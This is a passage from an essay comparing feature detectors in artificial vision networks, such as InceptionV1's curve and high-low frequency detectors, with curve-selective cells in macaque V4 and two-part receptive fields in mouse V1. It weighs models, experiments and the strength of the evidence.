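The optimised images have also suggested a more specific parallel. The curves in images optimised for InceptionV1's curve units have short perpendicular lines along both sides, a pattern called combing. Combing occurs in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained to recognise places instead of objects, and in units that detect straight lines.

No one has settled why combing happens. It may be because many curves in photographs have lines perpendicular to them, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, or because of fur along curved edges. It could also come from the network's wiring. Lines perpendicular to their preferred edge inhibit edge detectors in the network's second layer, and edges running alongside the curve seem to weakly inhibit curve units. A perpendicular line would then silence some of the edge detectors that inhibit the curve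 unit, and so raise its response. If so, combing is a by-product of a convenient way to build the detector and has little to do with what later layers need.

The suggested biological parallel comes from one recording of a macaque V4 cell, which used a procedure much like image optimisation. One of the most effective images was a circle with lines protruding outwards. The researchers who pointed this out rightly call it weak evidence.

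A shared quirk would be stronger evidence of similarity than a shared preference for curves, because many sensible designs for a visual system would include curve detectors, but far fewer would include ones that also respond to spokes. But this is one example, which someone noticed after finding combing in networks, and people can find a resemblance to something in almost any collection of strange images. The shape was also a complete circle, so the site may resemble a circle detector more than a curve unit.

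Another problem arises if a network helped to design the image, as in the method of Bashivan and colleagues. Curve units in networks show combing, meaning that lines perpendicular to the curve excite them. An optimiser using the network might therefore add spokes to a circle even if they don't affect the V4 cell, which might be responding to the circle alone. Researchers could settle this by showing the animal the circle with its spokes, without them, and with the same lines turned to run along the contour. If many curve-preferring V4 cells responded more to perpendicular lines, and other cells did not, combing would become serious evidence.

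### From AlexNet to newer models

Newer networks may resemble V4 more closely than AlexNet does, or less closely. Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw (2026), in *Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4*, compared several networks with recordings from a 96-electrode array in one macaque. A simple classifier using the V4 activity identified natural silhouettes twice as accurately as synthetic ones that lacked natural shape cues. Some middle layers of AlexNet and VGG, a similar network, also showed a modest advantage for natural shapes. The advantage was larger in ConvNeXT, a newer convolutional network, where accuracy rose by 43.5% with natural local cues and 63.1% with natural global ones. This hints that comparisons using AlexNet understate the resemblance between networks and V4. But a system that has learned from natural images might well handle natural shapes better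 however it represents them. The study is also a conference poster, and it reads out whole populations instead of matching units to cells.

Much of the recent work on single cells uses digital twins. In *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a twin of 205 V4 cells ranked 1.2 million photographs by how strongly each would excite a given cell. A language model then turned detailed captions of the top 15 into a short description of what the cell prefers. An image generator made new pictures from the description, and a search over position, size and rotation adjusted them to suit the cell. For 96.1% of the V4 cells, the best new picture produced a higher predicted response than 95% of photographs. Random photographs adjusted in the same way did so for only 8.8% of the cells.

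The descriptions combine curvature with texture and colour, and some mention eyes. Willeke and colleagues have also reported V4 cells that prefer eye-like patterns. An eye contains strong curves, so such a cell might well look like a curve or circle cell in a test with silhouettes. A curve cell could also be mistakenly described as an eye cell, since a caption is more likely to mention an eye than an arc at a particular angle.

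Unlike Bashivan and colleagues, Lad and colleagues did not show their new pictures to any animal. The twin supplied both the original ranking and the final score, so the test measures how well words can describe the twin. This kind of twin is built on a network trained on photographs, so it already contains a network's features and can't provide independent evidence that brains and networks share features. It is useful for choosing which images to show a monkey next, but the evidence has to come from the cells' own responses to those images.

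## How does the brain build curve selectivity, and does it do so as a network does?

A network unit and a neuron can respond alike to the same images but compute their responses differently. In InceptionV1, the weights show that pieces of contour along an arc excite a curve detector and the opposite curve inhibits it. Nobody has mapped the inputs to a curve-selective V4 cell in comparable detail. Researchers have instead modeled how such a cell could work, and measured when curve selectivity appears and which types of cell show it.

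### End-stopping

One proposal starts from end-stopped cells, which stop responding when a line runs past the ends of their receptive field. Dobbins, Zucker and Cynader put it forward in 1987 and returned to it in *Endstopping and curvature* (1989). Rodríguez-Sánchez and Tsotsos turned the idea into a working model, in which an end-stopped cell subtracts the responses of two displaced cells from that of a central one:

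r = max(0, g·C − g₁·D₁ − g₂·D₂)

C is the response of a simple cell in the centre. D₁ and D₂ are the responses of two complex cells that prefer the same orientation but lie further along the line in either direction. The g's set the strength of each input. (The full model also compresses very large responses.)

Take a cell that prefers horizontal lines, with g = 1 and g₁ = g₂ = 0.5. Place the displaced cells 30 pixels to the left and right, and let their response fall with the tilt α of the contour at that point as exp(−α²/2σ²), where σ = 20 degrees. The top of a circle of radius R has tilted by α = arcsin(30/R) at that distance. If C is 1 throughout, these invented values give:

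| Stimulus | Tilt at the displaced cells | D₁ and D₂ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long straight line | 0° | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gentle arc, R = 240 | 7° | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Tighter arc, R = 60 | 30° | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| The same arc upside down | 30° | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Short bar covering only the centre | none | 0 | 1.00 |

The cell responds more strongly to an arc than to a long line, but it responds even more strongly to a short bar, and it responds equally to arcs that open upward and downward. Rodríguez-Sánchez and Tsotsos acknowledge that their model cells respond most strongly to bars of a certain length, as real end-stopped cells do.

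To separate arches from cups, the model includes a second kind of end-stopped cell, whose displaced inputs are tilted at 45 and 135 degrees. If the input on the left prefers rising lines and the one on the right prefers falling lines, an arch activates both and the response drops to 0.25, while a cup leaves it at 1.00. A straight line still produces 0.92, so this cell is not a curve detector either, but the two kinds together can signal both how sharply a contour bends and in which direction. With four sizes of cell and two directions, the model has eight classes of curvature.

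The recordings link end-stopping to curvature, but they don't show that one produces the other. Hu and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Ponce, Hartmann and Livingstone that V4 cells with stronger end-stopping tended to prefer curves more strongly. They therefore asked whether their own curvature domains were really end-stopping domains. They mapped the places in V4 that responded more to small straight gratings, 1 degree wide, than to large ones, 4 degrees wide. In the one hemisphere where they show this comparison, about a third of the two maps overlapped. The curvature domains did prefer small straight gratings to large ones, but they responded much more to curves than to either.

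They also point out that if end-stopping alone were responsible, opposite curves should activate the same places, and mostly they do not. This is a good argument against the simple end-stopped cell, which responds equally to an arch and a cup, but not against the version with tilted inputs. The partial overlap is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the end-stopped cells that supply a V4 curve cell could be in V1 or V2, where a map of V4 would not show them. Gratings of different sizes differ in width as well as length, so the map may also include cells suppressed by light beside the receptive field, not just cells suppressed by light beyond its ends.

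### Adding up oriented inputs

Another class of model builds the curve from excitatory pieces. In the 2007 model by Cadieu and others, a V4 cell takes input from units that resemble complex cells in V1, each with a preferred orientation and a position in the receptive field. In simplified form, the response is

r = maxₚ Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(p + dᵢ)

where cᵢ is the response of the i-th oriented input, dᵢ its place within the pattern and wᵢ its weight. The maximum runs over nine overlapping positions p in a 3 × 3 grid, which gives the cell some tolerance to shifts. The sum has the same form as the one that a curve unit in InceptionV1 computes from its grid of weights. Two differences are that Cadieu's weights are never negative and that nothing comes between the oriented inputs and the V4 cell.

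A search procedure chose the inputs for each of Pasupathy and Connor's 109 cells. According to Mehrani and Tsotsos, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.72 for the shapes used in the fit and 0.57 for other shapes. The extended curvature model had reached 0.48 on shapes left out of its own fit, although the two tests divided the shapes differently. The end-stopping model's correlations were among the lowest of the models that Mehrani and Tsotsos compared, and its makers reported results for only 75 of the 109 cells.

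These figures favour a sum of oriented inputs, but a model with the wrong wiring can still fit the data well. The two accounts are also more similar than they sound. Mehrani and Tsotsos noticed that the inputs found by the search for one of Cadieu's units closely resembled those of an end-stopped cell.

An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by showing a cell its preferred arc, then only the middle of that arc. An end-stopped cell should respond at least as strongly to the fragment, because nothing now reaches the inhibitory inputs at the ends. A cell that adds up excitation along the whole arc should lose much of its response, just as the toy arch detector drops from 2.5 to 0.5 when only the top remains. A similar test has been done in V1. The curve cells that Tang, Lee and colleagues found there strongly preferred curves to bars, including short bars, so end-stopping alone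 cannot explain them.

The V4 maps are also inconsistent with a simple sum of orientation responses. V4 contains "pinwheel centres", points where patches that prefer different orientations meet. These points should respond well to curves if any mixture of orientation signals is enough, but Hu and colleagues found that most lay outside the curvature domains and responded about equally to curved and straight gratings. Within the domains, the summed responses to three straight gratings matching parts of the curve were about ten times weaker than the response to the curve. They conclude that V4 combines its oriented inputs non-linearly, perhaps in several steps.

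The result from V4 rules out simple addition but not the tangent algorithm, which includes a threshold because it rectifies the sum. If each of three pieces adds 1 and the constant b is −1, any piece on its own produces no response, while all three together produce a response of 2.

### Bulge or dent?

Neither account explains how a V4 cell could distinguish a bulge from a dent. The same arch is a bulge if the object lies below it and a dent if the object lies above. When Mehrani and Tsotsos simulated one of Cadieu's units, it responded about equally to a bulge and a dent in the centre of its receptive field. The tilted end-stopped cells have the same limitation, since they register only which way the contour bends.

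Mehrani and Tsotsos's own model adds "border-ownership" cells, which respond to an edge more strongly when the object is on one particular side of it. For a roughly horizontal piece of contour, their rule amounts to

convex = max(0, (B_down − B_up) · (O_below − O_above))

The B's are the responses of cells that prefer contours bending down or up, and the O's are the responses of cells that prefer an object below or above the edge. At the top edge of a disc, both differences are positive, so their product is positive too. If the object lies above the same arch, the O difference turns negative and the convex cell does not fire. A matching cell with the opposite sign then signals a dent.

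Physiologists have found border-ownership cells in the cortex, which makes the proposal plausible. But Mehrani and Tsotsos acknowledge that signals from these cells may arrive too late to shape V4 responses, according to earlier work on timing. They suggest that faster signals from MT, an area that processes motion, might provide the information instead.

The curve units of InceptionV1 don't seem to need such a step, because filling in a drawn shape doesn't change their response. Even if V4 detects arcs the way the network does, many of its cells must combine the arc with information about the object, which the tangent algorithm leaves out.

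### Connections among neighbouring cells

The models so far send signals from earlier cells to later ones, but cells within an area also exchange signals. A third account uses these lateral connections to strengthen responses to pieces of contour that lie on a common curve. The geometry is simple. If two short edges touch the same circle, and the line joining them is at an angle β, their orientations satisfy

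θ₂ = 2β − θ₁

A horizontal edge at the top of an arch has θ₁ = 0. If its neighbour lies to the right and 20 degrees below the horizontal, so that β = −20°, the neighbour should slope down at 40 degrees. If cells that meet this condition excite each other, their responses to the pieces of an arc will strengthen one another, while their responses to a random collection of edges mostly will not.

Zucker has worked on the geometry of curves since at least *On the computational neurobiology of curve detection* (Zucker, Dobbins and Iverson, 1990). In 2004 Ben-Shahar and Zucker argued that geometrical computations explain the pattern of long-range horizontal connections in the visual cortex. Such connections could help the cortex join the pieces of a contour and ignore clutter. It is less clear that they could make a single cell prefer an arc to a line, since the same geometry treats a straight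 line as a circle of infinite radius. The account would work best as an addition to one of the others. It predicts that curve selectivity would develop after cells first respond, because they need time to exchange signals.

### Orientation first, curvature later

If feedforward connections alone produce a V4 cell's curve tuning, that tuning could be present from the start of the cell's response. In *Curvature processing dynamics in macaque area V4*, Yau, Pasupathy and colleagues (2013) tested this against the alternative that curve tuning develops from tuning for simpler elements. They found that early V4 responses carried information about the orientations of individual pieces of contour, while tuning for curves, which combine several orientations, developed gradually over about 50 milliseconds. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in the same order, but across successive layers, whereas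 V4 seems to do so over time.

Chuyi Su and Yasmine El-Shamayleh found a similar delay in *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations*. In the cells they classed as selective, tuning for the orientation of bars reached their criterion at a median of 60 milliseconds, about when V4 cells begin to respond. Tuning for contour shape reached it at 110 milliseconds. The samples were small, with 31 cells selective for orientation, 12 for contour shape and nine for both. Orientation tuning also came first in those nine.

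Part of this delay may come from the measurement. Su and El-Shamayleh calculated selectivity over progressively longer stretches of the response, which contain more electrical pulses and so less noise. Noise probably affected the test for contour shape more, because that test required a correlation of 0.7 with the curvature model's predictions, while the test for orientation only required the best bar to drive the cell 1.5 times as strongly as the worst. A cell with fixed tuning for both properties could therefore pass the orientation test first. Su and El-Shamayleh also measured how long each kind of selectivity took to reach 90% of its final value, and the medians were 70 milliseconds for orientation and 120 for contour shape. This removes the difference in strictness but not the effect of noise. The agreement with Yau and colleagues makes a real delay likely, though its exact length is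 uncertain.

The delay need not arise within V4, since Yau and colleagues say it could also reflect signals from V1 and V2, or feedback from later parts of IT. *Temporal dynamics of 2D and 3D shape representation in macaque visual area V4* (2006) reports that responses to flat shapes changed over time in largely similar ways in V1, V2 and V4, with coarse information appearing before fine, although the V1 recordings came from a single animal. The curve cells that Tang, Lee and colleagues found in V1 could supply V4 with curve signals from the start, unless they too become selective late, which calcium imaging is too slow to determine.

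### Excitatory and inhibitory cells

Su and El-Shamayleh mainly wanted to find out which type of V4 cell is selective for shape. They injected viruses that made either excitatory or inhibitory cells produce a light-sensitive protein. If a cell fired within a few milliseconds of a flash of blue light, they could identify it as the targeted type. This gave them 59 excitatory cells from one macaque and 60 inhibitory cells from two others. They showed the monkeys bars at eight orientations and 13 shapes at eight rotations each.

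| | Excitatory | Inhibitory |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to images | 62% | 38% |
| Of those, selective for bar orientation | 74% | 69% |
| Of those, selective for contour shape | 37% | 6% |

The 6% is one cell, and even that cell may have been excitatory, because in earlier tests the virus for inhibitory cells reached its intended targets only 86 to 93% of the time.

The difference between the types is probably real but smaller than 37% against 6% suggests. At their best shape, inhibitory cells fired at a median of 17 pulses per second, compared with 31 for excitatory cells. Weaker responses usually give noisier data, which lowers the correlation with any model. The median correlations were closer than the percentages, at 0.64 for excitatory and 0.49 for inhibitory cells. But they fell to 0.48 and 0.16 on shapes left out of the fit, so the curvature model poorly predicts how a typical inhibitory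 cell will respond to a new shape. A measure that did not use the model also favoured excitatory cells, but the difference was not significant among the cells that responded fastest to the light, whose identity is most certain.

Differences between the monkeys are an unlikely explanation, because Su and El-Shamayleh also recorded 165 cells of unknown type at the same sites and found that their properties were similar in all three animals.

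### The network's circuit and the cortex compared

The tangent algorithm makes several separate claims about wiring, and the evidence from the cortex bears on them unequally.

| In InceptionV1 | In the cortex | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oriented pieces excite the detector at points along the arc | Orientation tuning precedes curve tuning, and the arrangement of the pieces matters | Indirectly supported |
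| Opposing curves inhibit it | Some contours suppress V4 cells, but inhibitory cells are rarely selective for contour shape | Effect supported, wiring doubtful |
| The signal passes through once | Curve tuning seems to develop over about 50 ms | Probably contradicted |
| One unit can excite some later units and inhibit others | Excitation and inhibition mostly come from different cells | Contradicted |
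| Smaller curve detectors feed larger ones | V1 contains small curve cells, but their targets are unknown | Unmeasured |
| Detectors for different orientations have rotated copies of the same wiring | No data on the inputs of individual V4 curve cells | Unmeasured |

Two results support the importance of arrangement in the first row. Hu and colleagues' shuffled grating produced no structured map, and the spectral model that Oleskiw and colleagues tested failed for most V4 cells. Both results fit a cell that responds to particular orientations in particular places, but the support is only indirect because they would also fit an end-stopped cell with tilted inputs.

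The 2026 recordings matter most for the question of inhibition. Inhibition has visible effects in V4, where Karantzas and colleagues found that some arrangements of contours push cells below their resting rate. When Mehrani and Tsotsos allowed only excitatory inputs in their model, the median correlation on new shapes fell from 0.60 to 0.52. The drop is consistent with a role for inhibition, although a model with fewer options would often fit somewhat worse anyway.

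In InceptionV1, an early curve detector can directly inhibit a full detector of the opposite orientation through a negative weight. In the cortex, an excitatory cell would have to do this through an inhibitory cell. That inhibitory cell would need to be curve-selective itself to signal an opposing curve, and Su and El-Shamayleh found almost no curve-selective inhibitory cells in V4.

The cortex might instead inhibit a curve cell using cells tuned to the wrong line orientation for each part of the curve. Among the cells that responded to images, inhibitory ones were selective for orientation about as often as excitatory ones, so V4 has suitable cells. An inhibitory cell tuned to falling lines at the left end of an arch, and another tuned to rising lines at the right end, would suppress the response to a cup. The toy arch detector works this way, but it still responds weakly to a cup shifted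 sideways. Inhibition from curve-selective cells could prevent that response. If V4 has only orientation-selective inhibition, some of its curve cells might also respond to a shifted opposite curve. Experimenters could test this by moving the opposite curve around a cell's receptive field in small steps.

The conclusion about inhibitory cells could still change. The viruses hardly reached the middle layer of the cortex, where much of the input from earlier areas arrives, so the experiment would have missed curve-selective inhibitory cells there. More than half of the identified inhibitory cells did not respond to the images. Two of these did respond when they were also weakly stimulated with light, and their response to light and image together was far greater than the sum of their responses to each alone. Some inhibitory cells may therefore respond to images only when other inputs are active,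 and nobody knows what shapes they would then prefer.

The difference in timing may matter less than it seems, because a group of cells that repeatedly updates its responses can perform the same arithmetic as a stack of layers, with each round taking the place of a layer. Signals reach each successive area about 10 milliseconds after the last, so 50 milliseconds leaves time for V4 cells to exchange signals with one another or with other areas several times. Excitatory cells also kept up their responses longer than inhibitory ones, which Su and El-Shamayleh suggest may reflect such exchanges. V4 could add up evidence along the tangent over several rounds. The recordings make a single fast pass unlikely, but they don't show what V4 does with the extra time.

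### Using AlexNet to guess at V4's algorithm

Some researchers now use networks to propose how V4 works. Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025), in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, say that almost nothing is known about the algorithms that produce V4's responses to parts of objects. They started from AlexNet's third layer, the one whose responses most resemble V4's, and traced how its units depend on the second layer. They then traced the second-layer units back to the Gabor-like filters of the first.

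One hypothesis from this work is that V4 cells that respond to parts of solid shapes depend almost entirely on differences in brightness and on coarse patterns, while cells that respond to flat shapes depend more on differences in colour. Chen and colleagues describe initial tests in V4 but report no results, and plan further experiments in V1 and V2.

This is a sensible way to use a network, because it yields a prediction about inputs that could easily be false. A positive result would still be limited evidence for a shared algorithm, because colour might help any visual system find flat outlines, whether it then adds up tangents or subtracts the responses of displaced cells. A negative result would be easier to interpret, since it would mean that AlexNet's third layer can resemble V4 in its responses while using different information from the image.

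## Has an artificial network foretold a feature later found in a brain?

Physiologists recorded curve-selective cells in monkeys years before anyone studied the curve units of InceptionV1. That order weakens the comparison, because researchers who know that the cortex responds to curves are more likely to look for and notice curve units in a network. The resemblance could also be a coincidence, or arise because curves are useful to almost any visual system.

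A feature that turns up unexpectedly in a network, and only later in an animal, avoids most of these problems. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if networks could predict features unknown in biology, and biologists then found them, it would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis". Their one candidate was the high-low frequency detector. In 2026 a study of mice described cells with a similar preference. The match is partial, and the study was not designed to test the prediction.

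### Fine detail on one side, coarse pattern on the other

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in layer 3a of InceptionV1, which also contains the early curve detectors. Each unit responds when one side of its receptive field contains a pattern of high spatial frequency (one that repeats many times over a short distance) and the other side contains a coarse or smooth one. Images optimised to activate these units always showed this contrast, even when the researchers also optimised for variety.

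In photographs, the units often responded to a textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. They also responded to brushed metal next to a shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark. Texture can change within a single object, so these units don't simply detect object boundaries.

The researchers also drew patterns with different frequencies on either side of a dividing line, varying the line's orientation and the ratio of the frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations. Together, like the curve detectors, the units form a family that covers the full circle.

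Their wiring is simpler than that of the curve detectors. A unit could get its orientation from earlier units that already respond to oriented texture boundaries, or it could arrange unoriented inputs in space. To find out which, the researchers factorised the weights from the third layer, which means that they approximated a large table of weights with a few groups of inputs, each with its own spatial pattern. They found the same two groups behind every detector. One responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse patterns, and both mostly ignore orientation. In simplified form, a detector computes

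r = max(0, b + Σ_d S(d) · [H(d) − L(d)])

where H(d) and L(d) are the strengths of fine and coarse patterns at position d. S(d) is positive on one side of the receptive field and negative on the other. One S is enough for both groups because their weights are close to mirror images.

Suppose S is +1 at a point on the left and −1 at a point on the right, and b is 0. Fine detail on the left (H = 1, L = 0) and a coarse pattern on the right (H = 0, L = 1) give 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping the sides gives −2, which rectification turns into 0. The result is also 0 if both sides are equally fine or equally coarse. The detector therefore ignores a difference in brightness between two plain surfaces, unlike an ordinary edge detector.

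This description leaves out some details, such as one third-layer input that already responds to texture contrasts. InceptionV1 also squeezes these weights through a small number of intermediate channels, which may make the two groups look unusually tidy. However, the researchers found similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

The next layer, 3b, uses the detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in 3b most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. These units combine the change in texture with other evidence, such as edges and colour contrast, and often respond regardless of which side has the finer texture. Some later units have negative weights from the detectors, which lets them respond to regions where an object continues without a break.

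The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. A version of AlexNet trained to recognise places also had a few candidates. The feature is common among convolutional networks, but these findings don't show whether animals have it.

### Recording, modelling and testing again

The mouse study, by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, asked a more general question: how can an image change without much reducing a cell's response? To find out, the researchers built digital twins of V1 and alternated between the twins and the living mice:

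1. Awake mice viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, while two-photon imaging recorded excitatory cells in the upper layers of V1.
2. Overnight, the researchers trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's response. The networks also took account of eye position, pupil size and running speed.
3. They used these networks to generate images that should excite particular cells.
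4. The next day, they found the same cells again and showed the mice the new images.

The median correlation between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for noise, was 0.71 across 33,714 cells in 14 mice. The researchers measured this on 100 photographs they had not used in training.

For each cell they tested further, they generated a most exciting input, the image with the highest predicted response. They then generated 20 "varied exciting inputs", which differ from one another as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of that response. To do this, a program adjusted the 20 images to minimise

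(1/20) · Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_best, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, and r_best is the predicted response to the most exciting input. The left-hand term penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of r_best. The right-hand term rewards a large distance d, in pixels, between the two most similar images, and λ sets its weight. Using the smallest distance instead of the average stops the program from producing a few clusters of near-copies.

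The researchers checked the method on simulated cells whose invariances they knew. As expected, the images were almost identical for simple cells, while for complex cells the stripes kept their orientation and spacing but shifted position.

### A receptive field in two parts

Some mouse cells behaved like simple cells and a few like complex cells. Many others had receptive fields in two parts. One part needed a particular pattern in a particular place. In the other, any piece cut from a preferred texture would do, much as any piece of a patterned fabric shows the same print. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They expressed it as a recipe for making images:

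image = m_V · T + m_F · B

T is a random piece of a texture optimised for the cell, B is the most exciting input, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts of the receptive field. As an alternative, they made images in which the texture filled the whole receptive field.

The next table gives the responses of real cells in living mice. The percentages have different baselines, so they can't all be compared directly.

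| Image shown to the mouse | Response | As a share of the response to |
|---|---|---|
| Varied exciting inputs | 75% | Most exciting input |
| Most exciting input, fixed part masked | 74% | Most exciting input |
| Most exciting input, variable part masked | 33% | Most exciting input |
| Most exciting input, altered in random directions | 55% | Varied exciting inputs |
| Natural image patches similar to the most exciting input | 63% | Varied exciting inputs |
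| Two-part texture images | 86% | Varied exciting inputs |
| Whole-field texture images | 31% | Varied exciting inputs |

The varied images did not quite reach the predicted 85%, but they excited the cells more than both sets of control images, even though the controls were closer to the most exciting input pixel by pixel. The cells' tolerance therefore depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

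The comparison between 86% and 31% is the best evidence for the two-part description, because it shows that cells keep most of their response when the texture is confined to one part of the receptive field but lose most of it when the texture fills the whole field. The description is still a simplification, since 86% of 75% is only about 64% of the response to the most exciting input. Most of the tests used cells chosen for their high invariance, although Ding and colleagues report that the findings held for randomly chosen cells.

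Poor eyesight could produce a false invariance, because a mouse that can't tell two images apart will respond to both the same way. To check this, the researchers showed mice pairs of varied images and trained a classifier to identify each image from the activity of the V1 population. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. V1 as a whole can therefore distinguish images that evoke nearly the same response in a single cell.

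The microscope imaging could also have merged two neighbouring cells, with one supplying the fixed part and the other the variable part. Ding and colleagues therefore recorded electrically from V1 in other mice, built twins from those recordings, and found similar levels of invariance. Cells whose electrical signals showed more signs of contamination by neighbours did not score higher for invariance. Eye movements could also blur part of a receptive field, but twins trained only on trials with little eye movement gave similar results. The two parts had no consistent spatial relationship to the region where single dots excite the cell, which is evidence against their being the familiar centre and surround.

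### Differences in frequency

The link to high-low frequency detectors comes from a further analysis of spatial frequency in 1,200 randomly selected cells. In about 77% of them, the variable part's preferred content had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part's. About 5% showed the reverse.

The method itself could produce this kind of bias. Pieces cut from a fine texture tend to look alike, while one piece of a coarse texture may be mostly dark and another mostly light. Fine textures would therefore be more likely to turn up in any region defined by its tolerance of shifts. Ding and colleagues applied the same procedure to simulated complex cells and found only a very small bias in the same direction, so the method probably contributes little to the result in mice.

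They next used the twins to test whether the cells respond to natural boundaries. They took more than a million crops from photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked, and selected the 100 crops with the highest predicted response for each cell. These crops were more likely than random ones to contain part of the outline. For 51% of cells, the outline also matched the division between the two parts better than in random crops, while for 5% it matched worse.

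Photographs differ in many ways besides frequency, so the researchers replaced the bird and its background with striped gratings. In some images, the stripes on either side of a boundary differed in spacing, orientation or both. Others showed a single grating with no boundary. The table shows which kind of image had the highest predicted response.

| Best image | Mouse V1 cells |
|---|---|
| Boundary with a difference in frequency only | 39.2% |
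| Boundary with a difference in orientation only | 21.6% |
| Boundary with differences in both | 38.3% |
| Single grating without a boundary | 0.9% |

Most simulated simple and complex cells (83% and 75%) preferred a single grating, so the choice of images alone doesn't explain the preference for boundaries. In total, 77.5% of the mouse cells preferred an image with a difference in frequency, and 59.9% preferred one with a difference in orientation. Frequency matters more, but the cells appear to respond to changes in texture generally.

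The effect of frequency also seems to be small in natural images. Finer natural patches tended to raise the predicted response when the researchers put them in the variable part of the receptive field, and to lower it when they put them in the fixed part. The median correlations were 0.09 and −0.14, so fineness explained 2% or less of the variation in a typical cell.

In University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), a press release on the study, co-author Alexander Ecker says that the predicted best images "are not fantasies of our AI model" because experiments in mice confirmed them. This is true of the images in the table of recorded responses. But Ding and colleagues tested the bird crops and gratings only on the twins, so the preference for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns is still a prediction about the cells.

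### How close is the match?

Ding and colleagues write that their cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors and that the feature may be common to biological and artificial systems for detecting boundaries. The cells do resemble the detectors in that both have a two-sided receptive field, with one side preferring finer patterns than the other, an arrangement suited to detecting the boundary between an object and its background.

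The mouse cells, however, are more selective than the network's detectors. In the network, one group of inputs responds to fine patterns in general and the other to coarse patterns in general. When the researchers replaced a mouse cell's preferred texture with textures preferred by other cells, the response to the two-part images fell to 74%. When they replaced the fixed pattern with random natural patches, it fell to 55%. The wiring of a high-low frequency detector suggests that such changes should affect it less if the frequencies stay the same.

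In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the study's April 2025 preprint, Ding, Tran and colleagues describe another control that makes this difference clearer. It used images with a different shiftable texture in each part of the receptive field, which is closer to what the network units seem to prefer. In the twins, these images produced only 69% of the response to the two-part images with a fixed pattern. The mouse feature thus depends on the fixed pattern, which has no obvious counterpart in the network's wiring. But the researchers who studied the network did not test how its units respond when each pattern shifts, so the real units may be less tolerant of shifts than their wiring suggests.

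The features also differ in how common they are. InceptionV1 has fifteen high-low frequency detectors in one layer, among many other kinds of unit. In the mouse, roughly three-quarters of the cells tested show the frequency bias, and invariance varies continuously from cell to cell. This looks more like a general property of mouse V1 than a separate family of detectors. Ding and colleagues don't group the cells by the orientation of the line between the two parts, so it isn't known whether the cells cover all orientations as the network's family does.

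In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report that receptive fields in mouse V1 diverge from the Gabor-like ones of primates, so a feature of mouse V1 may be missing from monkey V1 or occur in a later area. In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) developed a way to group cells by their invariances and applied it to a model of macaque V1. They found several groups, including simple and complex cells. Their method could help to find two-part cells in monkeys, but these groups are not evidence that monkeys have high-low frequency detectors.

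### Did the twin put the feature there?

Like InceptionV1, the digital twin is a convolutional network that learned from ImageNet photographs. If such networks tend to form high-low frequency detectors, the twin might have them even if the mouse does not.

However, the mouse twins' three convolutional layers learned only to predict the responses of cells, whereas the V4 twins described earlier were built on a network that had already learned to classify photographs. The mouse twins' features therefore could not have come from learning to classify objects. The photographs also can't have shaped the mice's cells in the way they shaped InceptionV1, since the mice had grown up without them.

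Several controls reduce the concern further. Twins of simulated simple and complex cells had the same architecture and also used ImageNet photographs, but they did not show the mouse cells' preference for boundaries. Changing the twin's architecture or the method of generating images still produced similar varied images for the mouse cells. Most importantly, real cells responded to the images. If the two-part structure were only an artifact of the twin, there would be no reason to expect two-part images to work so much better in real cells than whole-field textures.

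These controls support the two-part structure more than the frequency bias. The varied images excited real cells, but nobody changed only the frequency on one side and recorded the cells' responses. The twin could correctly predict which images excite a cell and still give frequency too much weight, particularly because photographs often combine a sharp subject with a blurred background.

### Was it a prediction?

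Olah and colleagues named one candidate in advance, which limits the scope for searching hundreds of network features for one that happens to match. But they did not say which animal or brain area it would appear in, how common it would be, or which changes the cells would tolerate. Cells that respond to fine texture beside blur could have counted as a success in either monkey V4 or mouse V1. This makes the prediction easier to confirm than one that specifies a tuning curve.

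It is also debatable whether the feature was unknown. Ding and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Klymenko and Weisstein, which found that when two regions differ in spatial frequency, people often see the finer one as the object. A neuroscientist who knew this could have guessed, without any artificial network, that some cells would respond to such differences. The detailed two-part structure seems to be new, but the network did not predict it.

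The history of the mouse project suggests that the researchers reached their result without looking for the network's feature. Ding (2022), in *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, described the finding as a tolerance for shifts within one part of the receptive field and did not mention frequency differences. By a 2023 preprint, the researchers had linked this division of the receptive field to boundaries defined by spatial frequency. In the abstract of the April 2025 version, they added that similar patterns with high and low frequencies strongly excite certain units in artificial networks, and took this as a sign of "universal visual representations".

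Ding and colleagues support the comparison in that sentence by citing the 2021 article on InceptionV1, and their own experiments do not include InceptionV1's units. The abstract of the published paper omits the sentence, and the discussion replaces "striking resemblance" with the milder "closely parallels".

The two projects had some contact. The 2020 essay includes thanks to Sophia Sanborn for discussing possible connections between its work and neuroscience, and she co-authored the 2025 preprint and the 2026 paper. The mouse researchers may therefore have known about the prediction when they interpreted their results. That knowledge is unlikely to have produced the finding, because Sanborn did not co-author the earlier version by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023), which already included the frequency result. Knowing about the prediction also could not have made real cells respond to the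 images. It could more easily have affected the decision to describe the cells as a parallel to the network's units.

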